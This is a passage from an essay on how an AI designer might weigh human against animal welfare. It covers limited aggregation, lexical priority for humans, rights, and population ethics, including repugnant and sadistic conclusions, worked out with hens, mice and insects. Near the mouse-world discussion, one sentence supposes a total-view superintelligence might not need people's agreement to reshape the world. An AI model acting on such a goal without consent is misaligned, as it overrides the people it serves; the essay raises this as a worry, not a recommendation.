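| Link 1 | 30 | 0.25 | 7.5 |
| Link 2 | 90 | 0.125 | 11.3 |
| Link 3 | 270 | 0.063 | 16.9 |
| Link 4 | 810 | 0.031 | 25.3 |
| End: the hens under option F | 1,000 | 0.033 | 33.2 |

Each row looks worse than the one above it. The last step is the easiest to accept, since more individuals lose and each loses slightly more. If "worse than" is transitive, meaning that if X is worse than Y and Y is worse than Z, then X is worse than Z, the hens' loss is worse than the humans', and the AI should choose option A.

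Someone who favors option F must reject a link or reject transitivity. Rejecting a link means accepting a sharp threshold below which losses don't add up, so that many losses of 0.063 could outweigh a larger one but no number of losses of 0.031 could. But the chain continues, and someone who accepts both transitivity and every link must also accept that, after 20 links, the AI should prevent 35 billion beings from each losing about half a millionth of a human's scale rather than save the 10 humans from losing half of theirs.

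Many people find it absurd that any number of ant injuries could be worse than one elephant injury. In *Saving Animals, Saving Ourselves*, Sebo (2022) advises caution about this reaction, which may come partly from self-interest, prejudice against some species, or difficulty imagining large numbers. He compares one elephant suffering 100 units with a million ants suffering 0.00099 units each, which adds up to 990. Sebo finds every position in the debate at least somewhat implausible and looks for the least implausible one.

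### Discarding claims that are too small

Limited aggregation is a compromise under which an AI may add small claims together against a large one only if each is large enough to be relevant to it. Frances Kamm defends a strict version. She would not let one person's sore throat break a tie between two people who each face death. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, sets out a procedure that an AI could follow:

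1. Give a claim to each individual whose welfare depends on the choice.
2. Measure the claim by how much that individual stands to gain, and strengthen it if the individual would otherwise be badly off.
3. Compare each claim with the strongest competing claim, and discard it if it is too weak by comparison.
4. Add up the remaining claims and choose the option with the largest total.

Under this procedure, preventing enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh saving one young adult's life, but preventing any number of headaches cannot. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, reports a survey of 532 people, mostly philosophers and philosophy students, in which 64% gave both of these answers. Another 31% would save the life in both cases, and only 4% thought that preventing enough of either condition could outweigh saving the life. Voorhoeve warns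 that the sample was unrepresentative.

Voorhoeve also cites a real case from 1990, when officials in Oregon ranked treatments for Medicaid, the public health program for people with low incomes, by cost-effectiveness. They recommended putting tooth capping ahead of treatment for terminal appendicitis, which outraged the public. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that compassion for the dying could explain the outrage without any theory of relevance, but Voorhoeve thinks limited aggregation draws on that compassion.

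### Where the threshold falls for the hens

Let *r* be the smallest fraction of the strongest competing claim that a claim can reach and still count. In the worked case, the hens' claims count if

0.1 × *w* ≥ *r* × 0.5, or *w* ≥ 5 × *r*

When *w* is 0.332, the hens' claims count if *r* is no higher than about one fifteenth. The AI then adds them up, and option A wins by 33 to 5. If *r* is one tenth, the AI discards every hen's claim and chooses option F, even if there are a million more hens.

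The ratio of 15 to 1 depends on how the designer measures a claim. Voorhoeve's procedure strengthens the claims of those who would otherwise be badly off. The hens are worse off than the humans when both are measured in human units, so the square-root rule for priority shrinks the ratio to about 7 to 1. If the designer measures each claim on the claimant's own scale, a human's claim is 0.5 and a hen's is 0.1, a ratio of 5 to 1.

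| How the designer measures claims | Hen's claim | Human's claim | Ratio | Highest *r* at which hens count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In human units | 0.033 | 0.5 | 15 to 1 | 0.066 |
| In human units, with square roots | 0.049 | 0.347 | 7 to 1 | 0.14 |
| On each claimant's own scale | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 to 1 | 0.2 |

A threshold of one tenth therefore favors option F on the first measure and option A on the other two. Own-scale measurement fits the idea of taking up each individual's position, since a tenth of everything a hen's life can offer is a lot to the hen. But it would also make a large improvement in a springtail's life relevant to a human's loss, however faint the springtail's feelings, as would the rule that gives every species an equal range.

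Voorhoeve proposes a test for relevance that doesn't start from a number. A weaker claim is relevant if the person who holds it could put it ahead of a stranger's stronger claim when caring as much about themselves and as little about strangers as morality allows. For example, a person may save their own legs rather than a stranger's life, but may not let the stranger die to avoid a headache.

The test is hard to apply to a hen. A hen has no duties to strangers, so nothing limits how far it may favor itself, and even its slightest wish would pass the test. A designer could instead ask what a person in the hen's place might refuse to give up, but would then have to choose a scale again to decide whether that person faces a loss of 0.033 or 0.1.

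### Wildlife conflicts

In *Limited aggregation for resolving human-wildlife conflicts*, Eggel and Martin assume, for the sake of argument, that an animal's interest counts for less than a similar human interest. They divide interests into trivial ones, such as an undisturbed afternoon, and non-trivial ones, such as health and survival, and add up interests only within each category.

When a trivial interest conflicts with a non-trivial one, the number of individuals on each side does not matter. Farmers may chase any number of playful young hogs out of crops the farmers live on, because the hogs can play elsewhere, and people may not hunt foxes for fun, however many hunters enjoy it. Numbers do count when both interests are trivial or both are non-trivial. A forest walk by one to ten people might be wrong if it disturbed hundreds or thousands of animals. If animals outnumbered humans by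 something like 1,000 to 1, their interest in staying alive could outweigh the humans', which casts doubt on some mass culls to prevent disease.

In the worked case, the outcome depends on whether a rise from 0.3 to 0.4 is trivial for a hen. If it is, option F wins regardless of how many hens are affected. If it isn't, the AI has to add up the interests, and the result depends on values that Eggel and Martin leave to future research.

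Discarding small claims also limits the influence of the most numerous animals. The trait-based estimate of a black soldier fly's whole scale is 0.013. If *r* is one twentieth, even lifting flies from neutral to the best lives they can have would not count against a human's loss of 0.5. But it would count against a loss of 0.01, so billions of flies could outweigh the humans. Limited aggregation therefore protects people from large sacrifices for insects, but it does not limit how many small sacrifices they might have to make.

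Smaller human losses also strengthen the hens' case. If a superintelligence could reduce each human's loss to 0.01, each hen's claim of 0.033 would be the strongest in the worked case. Option A would then win under limited aggregation and even under strict pairwise comparison.

### Cycles and options nobody chooses

Limited aggregation can produce preferences that go around in a circle. Suppose *r* is one tenth and the AI can provide only one of three benefits:

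- F spares 10 humans a loss of 0.5 each, for a total of 5.
- P gives 100 pigs a gain of 0.2 each in human units, for a total of 20.
- A gives 1,000 hens a gain of 0.033 each, for a total of 33.

The AI prefers A to P, because a hen's claim is a sixth of a pig's and the hens have the larger total. It prefers P to F for similar reasons. But it prefers F to A, because a hen's claim is only a fifteenth of a human's. Someone who offered the AI two options at a time could get it to switch from F to P, from P to A and from A back to F, charging it a small price each time.

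With all three options available, the AI discards the hens' claims and chooses P. If F then became unavailable, it would switch from P to A, even though it was never going to choose F. An AI that was unsure whether F was possible would have a reason to investigate an option it knew it would reject.

Voorhoeve replies that ordinary morality has the same feature. Suppose you may decline to house an asylum seeker because doing so would go beyond your duty. Then a friend you have promised to host asks to stay. You may not break the promise just to protect your privacy, but you may break it to house the asylum seeker. The friend's request changes what you may do, even though he never moves in. Similarly, Voorhoeve thinks it is disrespectful to pass over someone with a grave claim to satisfy trivial claims, but not to satisfy fairly serious ones.

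Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that Voorhoeve fails to solve the problems of cyclic choice. Eggel and Martin prefer David Lefkowitz's answer, which groups harms into overlapping "orbits" and expects transitivity only among harms in the same orbit. This explains why the cycle arises, but an AI facing the three options above would still need a rule for choosing among them.

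### Mixed groups

In *On limited aggregation*, Tomlin (2017) finds the replies about cycles convincing but thinks the view fails when people on the same side have claims of different strengths. He imagines a lifeboat crew heading for 100 people who face mild impairment, rather than 10 who face severe impairment. The crew then learns that the first group also includes someone who is dying. Mild impairment is relevant to severe impairment but not to death, so the 100 claims no longer count. The 10 severe impairments outweigh the single death, so under this view the crew has to turn around.

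The same thing can happen with hens. Suppose each of 10 humans would lose 0.3 rather than 0.5 under option A. With *r* at one tenth, the hens' claims of 0.033 each are just large enough to count, and option A wins by 33 to 3. Now add an eleventh human who would gain 0.5 from option A. If the AI compares every claim with the strongest one on either side, it now discards the hens' claims, so adding a human who supports option A makes option F win by 3 to 0.5.

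The AI could avoid this by comparing each claim only with the strongest claim on the opposite side. But then it may count a claim on one side and ignore an identical claim on the other. Tomlin imagines 10 people facing severe impairment, whose claims together narrowly outweigh the claim of one person facing death. He then adds one person facing a mild impairment to the dying person's side and a billion such people to the other. The one mild claim counts because the strongest claim against it is a severe impairment, while the billion don't count because the strongest claim against them is a death. The AI could then switch to favoring the dying person.

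Mann's *The relevance view* defends and extends limited aggregation in response to Tomlin. Hart's *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (2024) answers a related objection from the philosopher Joe Horton, who argued that every version of limited aggregation leads to one of two unacceptable results. Either a losing group can become the winner after gaining fewer and weaker claims than its rival, or two losing groups can become the winners when the AI combines them.

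### Many decisions

A CEV would make many decisions, so its rule has to give good results over time. *Aggregation and Reductio* (Wu 2021) tests limited aggregation with three rescues that affect entirely different people. Wu assumes that saving 20 arms outweighs saving one life and saving 20 fingers outweighs saving one arm, but that no number of fingers outweighs a life. An agent who follows these judgments day by day saves the people in the middle column.

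| Day | Saved | Not saved |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 40 arms | 2 lives |
| Tuesday | 1,600 fingers | 80 arms |
| Wednesday | 1 life | 3,200 fingers |

Over the three days, the agent saves one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers, but could have saved twice as many of each by making the opposite choice every day.

Wu thinks a defender of limited aggregation must decide whether to judge each choice alone or plan the whole series. Judging each choice alone leads to the poor total above. Planning avoids it, but makes Monday's rescue depend on what happens later. A rescuer with a weak heart would have to save different people on Monday depending on whether the rescuer expected to live until Wednesday. An AI that planned this way would have to predict its future decisions and whether anyone would shut it down first. With plain adding, both approaches give the same answers in cases like this one.

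Whether the hens win can also depend on whether an AI judges its decisions separately or together. Suppose it makes 50 decisions, each a choice between raising all 1,000 hens by 0.01 of their own scale and sparing a different human a loss of 0.3. In a single decision, each hen's claim is worth 0.0033 in human units, about a ninetieth of the human's. With *r* at one tenth, that is too small to be relevant, so the hens lose every time. If the AI treats the 50 decisions as one policy, each hen stands to gain half its scale, worth 0.166 in human units. The hens' claims are then large enough to be relevant, and they total 166 against the humans' 15, so the hens win.

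### Risk

Limited aggregation also needs a way to measure claims when nobody knows who will suffer a loss. Suppose option A exposes each of 10 million people to a one-in-a-million chance of losing 0.5, instead of making 10 known humans lose 0.5 each. About 10 people will still lose that much.

On the *ex ante* approach, the AI discounts each claim by its probability. Each person's claim is then 0.0000005, far too small to count against a hen's 0.033, so the AI chooses option A. On the *ex post* approach, the AI looks at the losses that will actually occur, and it can be almost certain that someone will lose 0.5. With *r* at one tenth, it discards the hens' claims and chooses option F. Bastian Steuwer argues that the *ex post* approach faces a dilemma that leaves it far from well defined, which strengthens the case for *ex ante*.

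The *ex ante* version has its own difficulty, which Horton raised and Wu restates. People are surely permitted to cure someone's headache at a tiny risk to a stranger's life, as they do when they drive to buy aspirin. But if someone takes such a risk often enough, the result is a vast number of cured headaches and one death, which is the exchange that limited aggregation forbids.

### Putting humans first

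A designer could avoid comparing the sizes of human and animal claims by giving humans lexical priority, which means the AI would consider animals only to choose between options that are equally good for humans. Option F would then win in the worked case for any value of *w* and any number of hens. The chain of small trades would fail at the step where animals first replace humans.

Strict lexical priority for humans would leave animals with almost no influence, because two options are rarely exactly equal for humans. A loss of 0.001 to one human would outweigh saving a million hens from burning to death. If the AI also counted tiny probabilities of affecting humans, animals' interests might never affect its decisions.

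Several philosophers therefore limit human priority to conflicts between interests of similar importance. James Sterba lets humans sacrifice animals' basic needs to meet their own, but not to pursue luxuries. Donald VanDeVeer puts an animal's basic interest ahead of a human's trivial one, but puts the human first when both are basic. The worked case would then depend on whether the humans' interest in not losing half their scale is basic, which seems likely. Eggel and Martin object that giving humans priority regardless of numbers devalues animals without justification, even assuming that each animal matters less.

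VanDeVeer justifies the priority by humans' more complex psychological capacities, so his view, like Kagan's hierarchy, has trouble protecting humans who lack those capacities. Basing the priority on species would protect these humans, but VanDeVeer's justification would no longer support it.

Sebo describes a version based on neuron counts. An AI could group animals whose neuron counts fall within the same power of ten, add up welfare within each class, and always put a higher class ahead of a lower one. Humans would be two classes above chickens, so option F would win. But an animal just above a boundary would have absolute priority over one just below it, even if the two were nearly identical.

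### Rights as a limit on adding

Rights restrict adding in a different way. If someone has a right to something, others may not take it merely because that would produce a larger total. In the worked case, the effect depends on what everyone starts with. The AI may not impose option A if the humans already have what option F gives them and have a right to it. If the hens start with what option A gives them, and they have a right to it too, the AI may not take that away to provide option F.

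On some theories, a large enough benefit can override a right. Sebo considers a threshold at which one may kill a human to save more than 1,000 others. On an egalitarian view, saving 1,001 ants would be enough to justify killing a human. If a human counts for a million ants, it would take more than a billion ants. The same threshold would also protect the ants, since one could kill a million of them only to save more than 1,000 humans. If the humans in the worked case had this protection, the hens' gain would need to exceed 5,000 rather than 5, which would take about 151,000 hens.

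### Adding for animals but not for humans

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick described a view that gives such protection only to humans, and called it "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". Under this view, which Nozick did not accept, one should maximize the total happiness of all living beings but never sacrifice a human to do so. Sebo (2022) explains in *Kantianism for humans, utilitarianism for nonhumans?* that killing one person to save five people or five animals would be wrong, while killing one animal to save either group might be permissible. Many people seem drawn to a similar view, as the vaccine experiment by Caviola and colleagues suggests.

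Nozick's split view limits what an AI may do to humans, but doesn't require it to give them every benefit. If option A means taking welfare from the 10 humans, the view supports option F. But if the AI is distributing a new resource that nobody owns, it may add up the gains and give the resource to the hens.

Kant held that people must not be treated merely as means because they are rational agents. If only rational agents have this protection, the AI could sacrifice infants and some people with severe cognitive disabilities for a larger total, as it could animals. If every human has it regardless of capacity, a hen could reasonably have it as well. Harvard Medical School's *Medical Research on Animals and the Question of Moral Standing* gives a Kantian argument that painful, invasive or fatal experiments on animals are wrong, so accepting Kant's approach for people doesn't require rejecting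 it for animals.

The split view is also hard to accept when animals suffer severely. It would let the AI torture one hen to spare enough other hens a minor irritation, and exchanges like this lead people to reject adding up interests without limit among humans. If the protection for humans had no exceptions, the view would also forbid the AI to inflict a pinprick on one person to save a million hens from agony.

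Sebo favors one set of basic norms for all sentient beings, but thinks these norms may in practice support more Kantian rules for humans and more utilitarian ones for other animals. Reducing Suffering gives utilitarian reasons for treating humans this way. Even a painless murder frightens everyone who hears of it, and widespread fear makes people less willing to trust or trade with each other. These reasons give hens much less protection, because hens do not hear about killings on other farms. The same reasons would also fail to protect a human whose sacrifice nobody ever discovered.

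## Comparing populations of different size and species

When an AI's choice changes who exists, the AI needs a way to rank populations that differ in size and species. The simplest is the total view, which ranks populations by their total welfare.

### The repugnant conclusion with people and with hens

In 1984, Parfit pointed out that, on the total view, for any population of people with excellent lives, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living ranks higher. He called this the repugnant conclusion, and pictured the larger population living on "muzak and potatoes", with simple pleasures that only just outweigh the pains.

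People can reach this conclusion through steps that look harmless. *The Rebugnant Conclusion* (Sebo, 2023) starts with a million people who have a million units of pleasure each. Two million people with 999,999 units each seem better, and four million with 999,998 seem better still. After enough steps, everyone has almost no pleasure, but the total is far higher than at the start.

Kyllönen quotes a later version by Parfit that includes animals. On the total view, a world of humans living the best possible lives is worse than a world with enough of the earliest sentient animals, whose slight pleasures are "like those of cows munching grass or lizards basking in the sun".

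Suppose the AI can bring about either 10 humans at 0.8 or a flock of hens at 0.05 of their own scale. The humans' welfare adds up to 8. If *w* is 0.332, each hen's life is worth

0.05 × 0.332 = 0.0166

so 482 hens have a total of just over 8, and the total view ranks them above the 10 humans.

The result still holds with a lower *w*, but it takes more hens. With the neuron ratio of 0.0026, it takes about 61,500. Giving hens half the moral status of humans doubles the number, whatever *w* is. These figures compare populations over the same period, so if the humans live for 80 years and each hen for two, it would take 40 successive flocks of 482, or about 19,300 hens.

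### How much welfare a kilogram of food can produce

Philosophers who accept the repugnant conclusion often add that nobody would have to act on it. O'Brien (2024), who applies population ethics to animals, discusses three reasons. Michael Huemer argues that trying to maximize total welfare would not produce a drab, crowded world, because beyond some point each person's welfare would fall faster than the population grew. Torbjörn Tännsjö emphasizes that Parfit's larger population is imaginary. Outweighing ten billion excellent lives with lives a hundredth as good would take more than a trillion people. Finally, maintaining such a population would require governments to control childbearing indefinitely, which would be wrong and close to impossible.

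O'Brien thinks these reasons are much weaker for small animals. People already farm hundreds of billions of fish and crustaceans a year, so enormous animal populations are possible, although those animals may have bad lives. Mice are easy to breed in captivity, and controlling their reproduction interferes less with their autonomy than controlling human reproduction would with ours. A world full of mice also wouldn't have the high welfare per individual that Huemer expects of a large human population. A mouse lives for about two years, and its best moments are probably less intense than a human's.

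O'Brien compares species by their "efficiency of welfare production", the amount of welfare they produce from a given amount of resources. A human eats about 1.8 kilograms of food a day and a mouse about 3 grams, so one person's food would feed 600 mice. If mice and humans do equally well relative to the range of welfare each can experience, mice produce more welfare per kilogram of food whenever their range is more than 1/600 as wide as a human's. Extrapolating from Rethink Priorities' estimates for pigs and chickens, O'Brien assumes that it is a quarter as wide, which would make mice 150 times as efficient as humans.

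The ranking depends heavily on that assumption. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas cite a count that gives humans about 2,875 times as many cortical neurons as mice. If welfare rises in proportion to that number, humans are nearly five times as efficient as mice at turning food into welfare. This comparison counts only food, and including housing and energy would favor mice.

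If O'Brien's estimate is roughly right, a planner following the total view would fill the world with contented mice and keep only enough humans to look after them. Machines might eventually replace those humans, and digital animal minds might be more efficient than living mice. O'Brien dislikes this world because each life contains little welfare, nobody enjoys art or ideas, and there is hardly any wildlife or variety of species.

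A planner who thought that music and philosophy contribute vastly more to welfare than simple pleasures would favor humans instead. But on the total view, wild animals would still be a poor use of land, and wilderness should be replaced with room for more people. O'Brien concludes that people who find both worlds unappealing may need a richer theory than the total view.

The preference for a single species would be weaker if species used different resources. Sheep can graze on hillsides that are useless for growing grain for mice, so a planner might keep both. O'Brien also concedes that people would probably never agree to create a mouse world. But a superintelligence that followed the total view might not need their agreement.

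### Insects and factory farms

Sebo calls the insect version of the argument the "rebugnant conclusion". If a large population of insects would have more total welfare than a small population of humans, utilitarians should prefer to create the insects, other things being equal. Rethink Priorities' median estimate of a black soldier fly's scale is 0.013, so about 12,300 flies at 0.05 of their own scale would outrank the 10 humans.

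Sebo thinks utilitarians should accept this in theory. He thinks the biases that may distort people's reaction to the ants and the elephant can also make true moral conclusions seem implausible. In practice, utilitarians may still have reason to put humans first for now. People know little about how to give insects good lives, and what happens to humanity will probably determine how many beings can live well in the distant future.

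O'Brien answers that much of the practical difficulty does not arise with captive small mammals, since people understand them better than insects and can control how fast they breed. He also argues that putting humans first for the sake of the distant future only postpones the problem, because humans would be caring for themselves now so that their descendants could create more small animals later.

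In their 2026 response to Sebo, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong agree that certain ethical principles would require a "radical deprioritization" of humanity. Someone who finds that result absurd could reject the principles for that reason. Sebo's account of human bias weakens this argument but doesn't refute it, since biased people can still be right.

The philosopher Vera Flocke makes a related argument about animal advocacy in her 2026 article *The Repugnant Conclusion of Effective Animal Altruism*. Her target is the idea that advocates should choose whatever maximizes the total welfare of animals. She argues that this could require building more factory farms, and bases the argument on another of Parfit's puzzles, the mere addition paradox. A version with hens, using their own scale, goes like this:

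| Step | Hens and their welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Start with a small flock | 100 at 0.8 | 80 |
| Add hens in a crowded barn | 100 at 0.8 and 100 at 0.1 | 90 |
| Give all the hens the same conditions | 200 at 0.46 | 92 |

The second step adds 100 lives worth living without harming any hen. The third raises total welfare and distributes it equally. If both steps are improvements, 200 hens at 0.46 are better than 100 at 0.8, and repeating the steps leads to huge barns full of hens whose lives are barely worth living.

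Critics reply that hens on factory farms have welfare below zero, so adding them makes things worse. Flocke answers that her argument requires only that a factory farm could give hens welfare slightly above zero. She also sees little evidence that hens in cage-free barns have welfare below zero. But she agrees with a critic that deciding how much pleasure makes up for a given pain is partly a value judgment.

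Flocke does not want anyone to build these farms. Some defenders of meat argue that farming does animals a favor by giving them life, and she thinks that maximizing total welfare comes uncomfortably close to that argument, which she takes as a reason to stop maximizing. An advocate of maximizing could reply that a barely tolerable barn is seldom the best use of land and money, since a sanctuary or a colony of mice might produce more welfare. That reply might remove the need to build barns, but the advocate would then have to accept O'Brien's mouse world.

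### Lives below zero

A life at zero welfare is neither good nor bad for the individual living it. For humans, Flocke compares this to being indifferent between living and suicide. We can't make that comparison for hens. Small errors in locating zero can reverse the total view's recommendation.

If 1,000 hens each have a welfare of −0.1, their total welfare is −33.2 in human units, so the world would be better by 33.2 if none of them had hatched. Halving the flock would do as much good as raising every hen's welfare to −0.05. An AI following the total view would therefore compare the cost of improving farms with the cost of closing them. If each hen's welfare were 0.1 instead, closing the farms would make the world worse, setting aside any benefits to humans.

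The uncertainty is just as great for wild animals. Many species produce far more young than can survive, and most of the newborns starve or are eaten. Suppose a frog lays 1,000 eggs, and the two tadpoles that reach adulthood each have a life worth 0.3 on the frog's scale. The total is about −0.4 if each of the other 998 has a life worth −0.001, but about 0.1 if each has a life worth −0.0005.

Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1995 that suffering probably outweighs enjoyment in nature. In a 2019 paper, he and Zach Groff acknowledged that the earlier work may have overestimated how intensely animals suffer when they die young. An AI would also have to decide at what age tadpoles become sentient, because those that die earlier would not count.

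If the AI concluded that most wild lives were below zero, the total view would favor having fewer wild animals, unless the AI could improve their lives without giving up too much else. Flocke warns against setting the standard for a good life too high for this reason, since anyone who does may have to choose between overhauling ecosystems and eliminating wildlife. This is a reason to check a proposed zero carefully, but it doesn't show that wild animals have good lives.

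Under the total view, a population that includes severe suffering can also rank higher if it has enough slightly good lives. For example, 100 hens at −0.5 contribute −16.6 and 1,500 hens at 0.05 contribute 24.9. Their combined total of 8.3 ranks them above the 10 humans at 0.8. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius calls this kind of result the very repugnant conclusion.

### Critical levels

A natural response is to count a new life as an improvement only if its welfare exceeds some level above zero, called the critical level. If *u* is an individual's welfare in human units and *c* is the critical level, the value of a population is the sum of

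*u* − *c*

for everyone in it. With *c* at 0.02, the 10 humans at 0.8 are worth 7.8. A hen at 0.05 of its own scale has a welfare of 0.0166, so it contributes −0.0034, and adding more such hens only makes the total lower.

This blocks the repugnant conclusion for those hens but has another disturbing result. Adding 1,000 of them contributes −3.4. Adding one individual with a welfare of −3, whose suffering is three times as bad as the best human life is good, contributes −3.02. The AI would therefore rather create that one life of torment than 1,000 hens with slightly good lives. Arrhenius named the human version of this result the sadistic conclusion. The AI would also rather create one life at −1 than any flock of more than 300 of these hens.

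A level of 0.02 is also too low to stop many low-welfare lives from outweighing a few high-welfare ones. Hens at 0.1 of their own scale have a welfare of 0.0332, which is above the level, so 591 of them outrank the 10 humans. But raising the level makes small animals harder to accommodate. Above 0.332, adding even a hen with the best possible life would make the world worse. The best possible life for a black soldier fly is worth only 0.013, so adding any fly already makes the world worse at a level of 0.02.

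Separate critical levels for each species seem to offer a way out. Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson proposed a higher level for humans than for mice or fish, on the grounds that humans can care about their past and future. Cato and Ishida (2022), in *Multi-species population ethics with critical levels*, examine what follows from different choices. As long as no critical level is negative, the animals' level decides which of two problems arises:

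- At zero, every life worth living adds something, so enough animals with barely good lives outrank any number of happy humans. This is the animal repugnant conclusion.
- Above zero, an animal whose life is good but below the level subtracts something. Enough such animals rank below a single human with a life not worth living, which is the animal sadistic conclusion.

Cato and Ishida prove that a rule of this kind can avoid one of these conclusions only by accepting the other. Giving extra priority to the worse off within each species doesn't help, and neither does multiplying human welfare by a large constant, because a large enough number of animals can offset the constant. A negative critical level wouldn't help either, since it would count adding some lives not worth living as an improvement.

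A higher level for humans also creates a problem, which Patrick Williamson calls the flipped repugnant conclusion. Suppose the human level is 0.2 and the hens' level is zero. A civilization of people with welfare of 0.19 then has negative value, however large it is, so a single hen with a barely good life ranks above it.

Cato and Ishida doubt that humans should have the higher level. They imagine humanlike beings with much weaker minds, who would presumably get a lower level by the same reasoning. Creating one of them would then be better than creating an ordinary human with the same welfare, which seems backward. They lean toward setting the humans' level lower than the animals' and accepting the animal sadistic conclusion, though they admit this may sound speciesist.

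Cato and Ishida also describe a rule that avoids both problems. The AI first compares the human parts of two populations using critical levels, and considers the animals only if the human parts tie. No number of hens can then outrank 10 happy humans, and one miserable human cannot outrank a flock of contented hens. The drawback is that the rule gives one species absolute priority. They suggest that this priority may be easier to defend over insects than over whales, but like any strict lexical priority for humans, it would leave animals with almost no influence.

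Parfit preferred to rank the good things in a life rather than the species. In his example, no amount of muzak and potatoes can make up for the loss of Mozart. This ranking also gives the 10 humans priority over the hens, if hens lack the superior goods. But Kyllönen cites Clare Palmer's worry that if psychologically complex animals rank so highly, people could make up for the extinction of wild species by breeding more livestock, or more humans.

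### Average welfare and the animals already here

The average view ranks populations by welfare per individual, so it ranks 10 humans at 0.8 above any number of hens at 0.0166. But it has strange implications when animals are added to a human population. If 1,000 hens at 0.9 of their own scale join the 10 humans, average welfare falls from 0.8 to about 0.30. If one human with a welfare of −1 joins them instead, the average falls only to about 0.64. An AI using this view would therefore add the miserable human rather than 1,000 hens with nearly the best lives hens can have.

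When everyone is suffering, adding more sufferers can count as an improvement on the average view. If the only existing hen has a welfare of −0.5, adding a million hens at −0.49 would raise the average.

Sheer numbers matter little on the average view, or so it seems if the two populations are considered alone. Tarsney and Thomas show that they matter a great deal when a choice leaves a very large population unaffected. Suppose this background population has *N* members with an average welfare of *b*. Adding *n* individuals with a total welfare of *T* changes the average to

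*b* + (*T* − *n* × *b*) / (*N* + *n*)

When *N* is very large, the denominator is almost the same for every option, so the ranking depends on *T* − *n* × *b*. This is the critical-level formula, with the background's average welfare, *b*, as the critical level. If *b* is close to zero, the average view ranks options almost exactly as the total view does.

Even a small background population can reverse the average view's ranking. The 10 humans have a total welfare of 8, while 1,000 hens at 0.05 of their own scale have a total of 16.6. Considered alone, the humans have a far higher average. But if 911 other beings with zero welfare exist in both cases, the average view ranks the hens higher.

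The real background population is much larger. Tarsney and Thomas conservatively assume that 100 billion mammals were alive at any time over the last 66 million years, and that a tenth of them died and were replaced each year. This gives about 6.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> past mammals. Including all vertebrates over the last 500 million years gives about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup>. Most of these animals were small and lived briefly, so their average lifetime welfare was probably close to zero, perhaps slightly negative.

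A slightly negative average would make the problem worse. Suppose the background's average is −0.01 and the background is large enough for the critical-level formula to be accurate. A life with a welfare of −0.005 is not worth living, but adding it still raises the average. Adding just over 1,620 such lives would rank above adding the 10 humans at 0.8.

A supporter of the average view could tell the AI to ignore everyone it can't affect, including all past animals. Tarsney and Thomas object that the AI might then improve its own part of the world while making the world as a whole worse. They also show that two agents using this rule at different times can produce an outcome that both consider worse than one they could have reached together. Ignoring the past also wouldn't remove the background population, because most choices will barely change how many wild animals there are at each level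 of welfare over the next century.

The background population remains large even when simpler animals count for less. Tarsney and Thomas weight past mammals by lifespan and cortical neurons, treating them all as mice, and still get one equivalent to about 23 trillion humans, thousands of times the present human population.

Views between the total and average views, on which extra lives matter less as a population grows, also behave like a critical-level view when the background population is large enough. A designer can't rely on this for every decision, because averaging would still make a difference if the AI influenced a future population larger than the background.

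### Individuals who may never exist

Another way to avoid the repugnant conclusion is to deny that merely possible beings have any claim to exist. On a person-affecting view, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. If an AI creates the 10 humans, the 482 hens never exist and so lose nothing. This view fits CEV fairly well, because CEV's extrapolation base includes beings that exist now and excludes hens that might hatch next year.

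Almost any change to a farm also changes which hens hatch. Suppose an AI can breed either a flock with a welfare of 0.1 per hen or a different flock with 0.6 per hen. If it breeds the first, it doesn't make those hens worse off, because they would not have existed if the AI had bred the second. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Kyllönen describes one remedy, which is to count an action as harmful if it leaves a being below an acceptable level of welfare, even if that being could not have had a better life.

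Many people hold the simpler view that adding happy lives is neither good nor bad. This leads to a contradiction if it means that the outcomes with and without those lives are equally good. Adding hens with a welfare of 0.1 to the 10 humans would be as good as adding no hens, and so would adding the same hens with a welfare of 0.6. The two outcomes with hens would therefore be equally good, even though every hen is better off in the second. Someone could say instead that the outcomes with and without hens can't be ranked, but an AI choosing between them would still have to pick one.

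On a related view, creating a happy life is neutral but creating a miserable one is bad. This explains why an AI shouldn't breed hens for a life of pain, but seems to give it no reason to breed contented ones. If every flock contains some hens with bad lives, then on this view breeding none would always be better, even if nearly all the hens would be happy.

Flocke is more sympathetic to Johann Frick's approach, which starts with reasons for action rather than with a measure of how good outcomes are. On this approach, someone can have a reason to give a hen a good life once it exists without having a reason to create as many good lives as possible. Flocke does not claim that this solves every problem in population ethics. To apply the approach to an AI, someone would have to replace the score for each population with written rules about what the AI owes to the beings it creates.

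### Enough for each species

Kyllönen's two-level account also avoids ranking a population higher just because it is larger. Its first level is the flourishing threshold for each species. A life above the threshold adds no value, while a life below it counts against the population in proportion to the shortfall. With thresholds halfway up each scale, as before, the 10 humans at 0.8 have no shortfall. Each of the 482 hens at 0.05 falls short by 0.45 of its own scale, or 0.149 in human units, for a total of 72. The humans therefore rank higher, and adding more such hens only increases the hens' total shortfall.

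The second level concerns population size. Many animals need others of their kind for company or mating, so when a population becomes too small, its members are more likely to fall below their own thresholds. Conservation biologists often define a viable population as one with at least a 95% chance of lasting 100 years. Kyllönen bases the population threshold on what individuals need to flourish, so it may be higher for social species.

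This gives rare animals special importance without treating a species as valuable in itself. When a predator kills a gazelle in a large herd, the only loss is that gazelle's shortfall. In a herd close to extinction, the death also makes it harder for the survivors to find mates. An AI might therefore protect the second herd from predators but not the first, as long as the predators didn't suffer a greater shortfall from losing their prey.

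Robert Huseby describes two objections to views like this, on which lives above the threshold add nothing. They imply that billions of joyful people are no better than two lizards basking in the sun, and that the lizards are better if just one of those people falls slightly below the threshold. Huseby thinks this may still be less implausible than the very repugnant conclusion. Kyllönen adds that the practical lesson is to help the person below the threshold rather than to praise the lizards.

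An AI that treated the ranking as its goal might see no reason to keep humans and animals in existence. The first level of the account ranks an empty world at least as high as any other, since a world without individuals has no shortfalls. The second level wouldn't change this, because it matters only through its effects on individuals. A designer would have to add a separate reason, and Kyllönen allows for this by letting other values, such as the value of species, enter the overall judgment.

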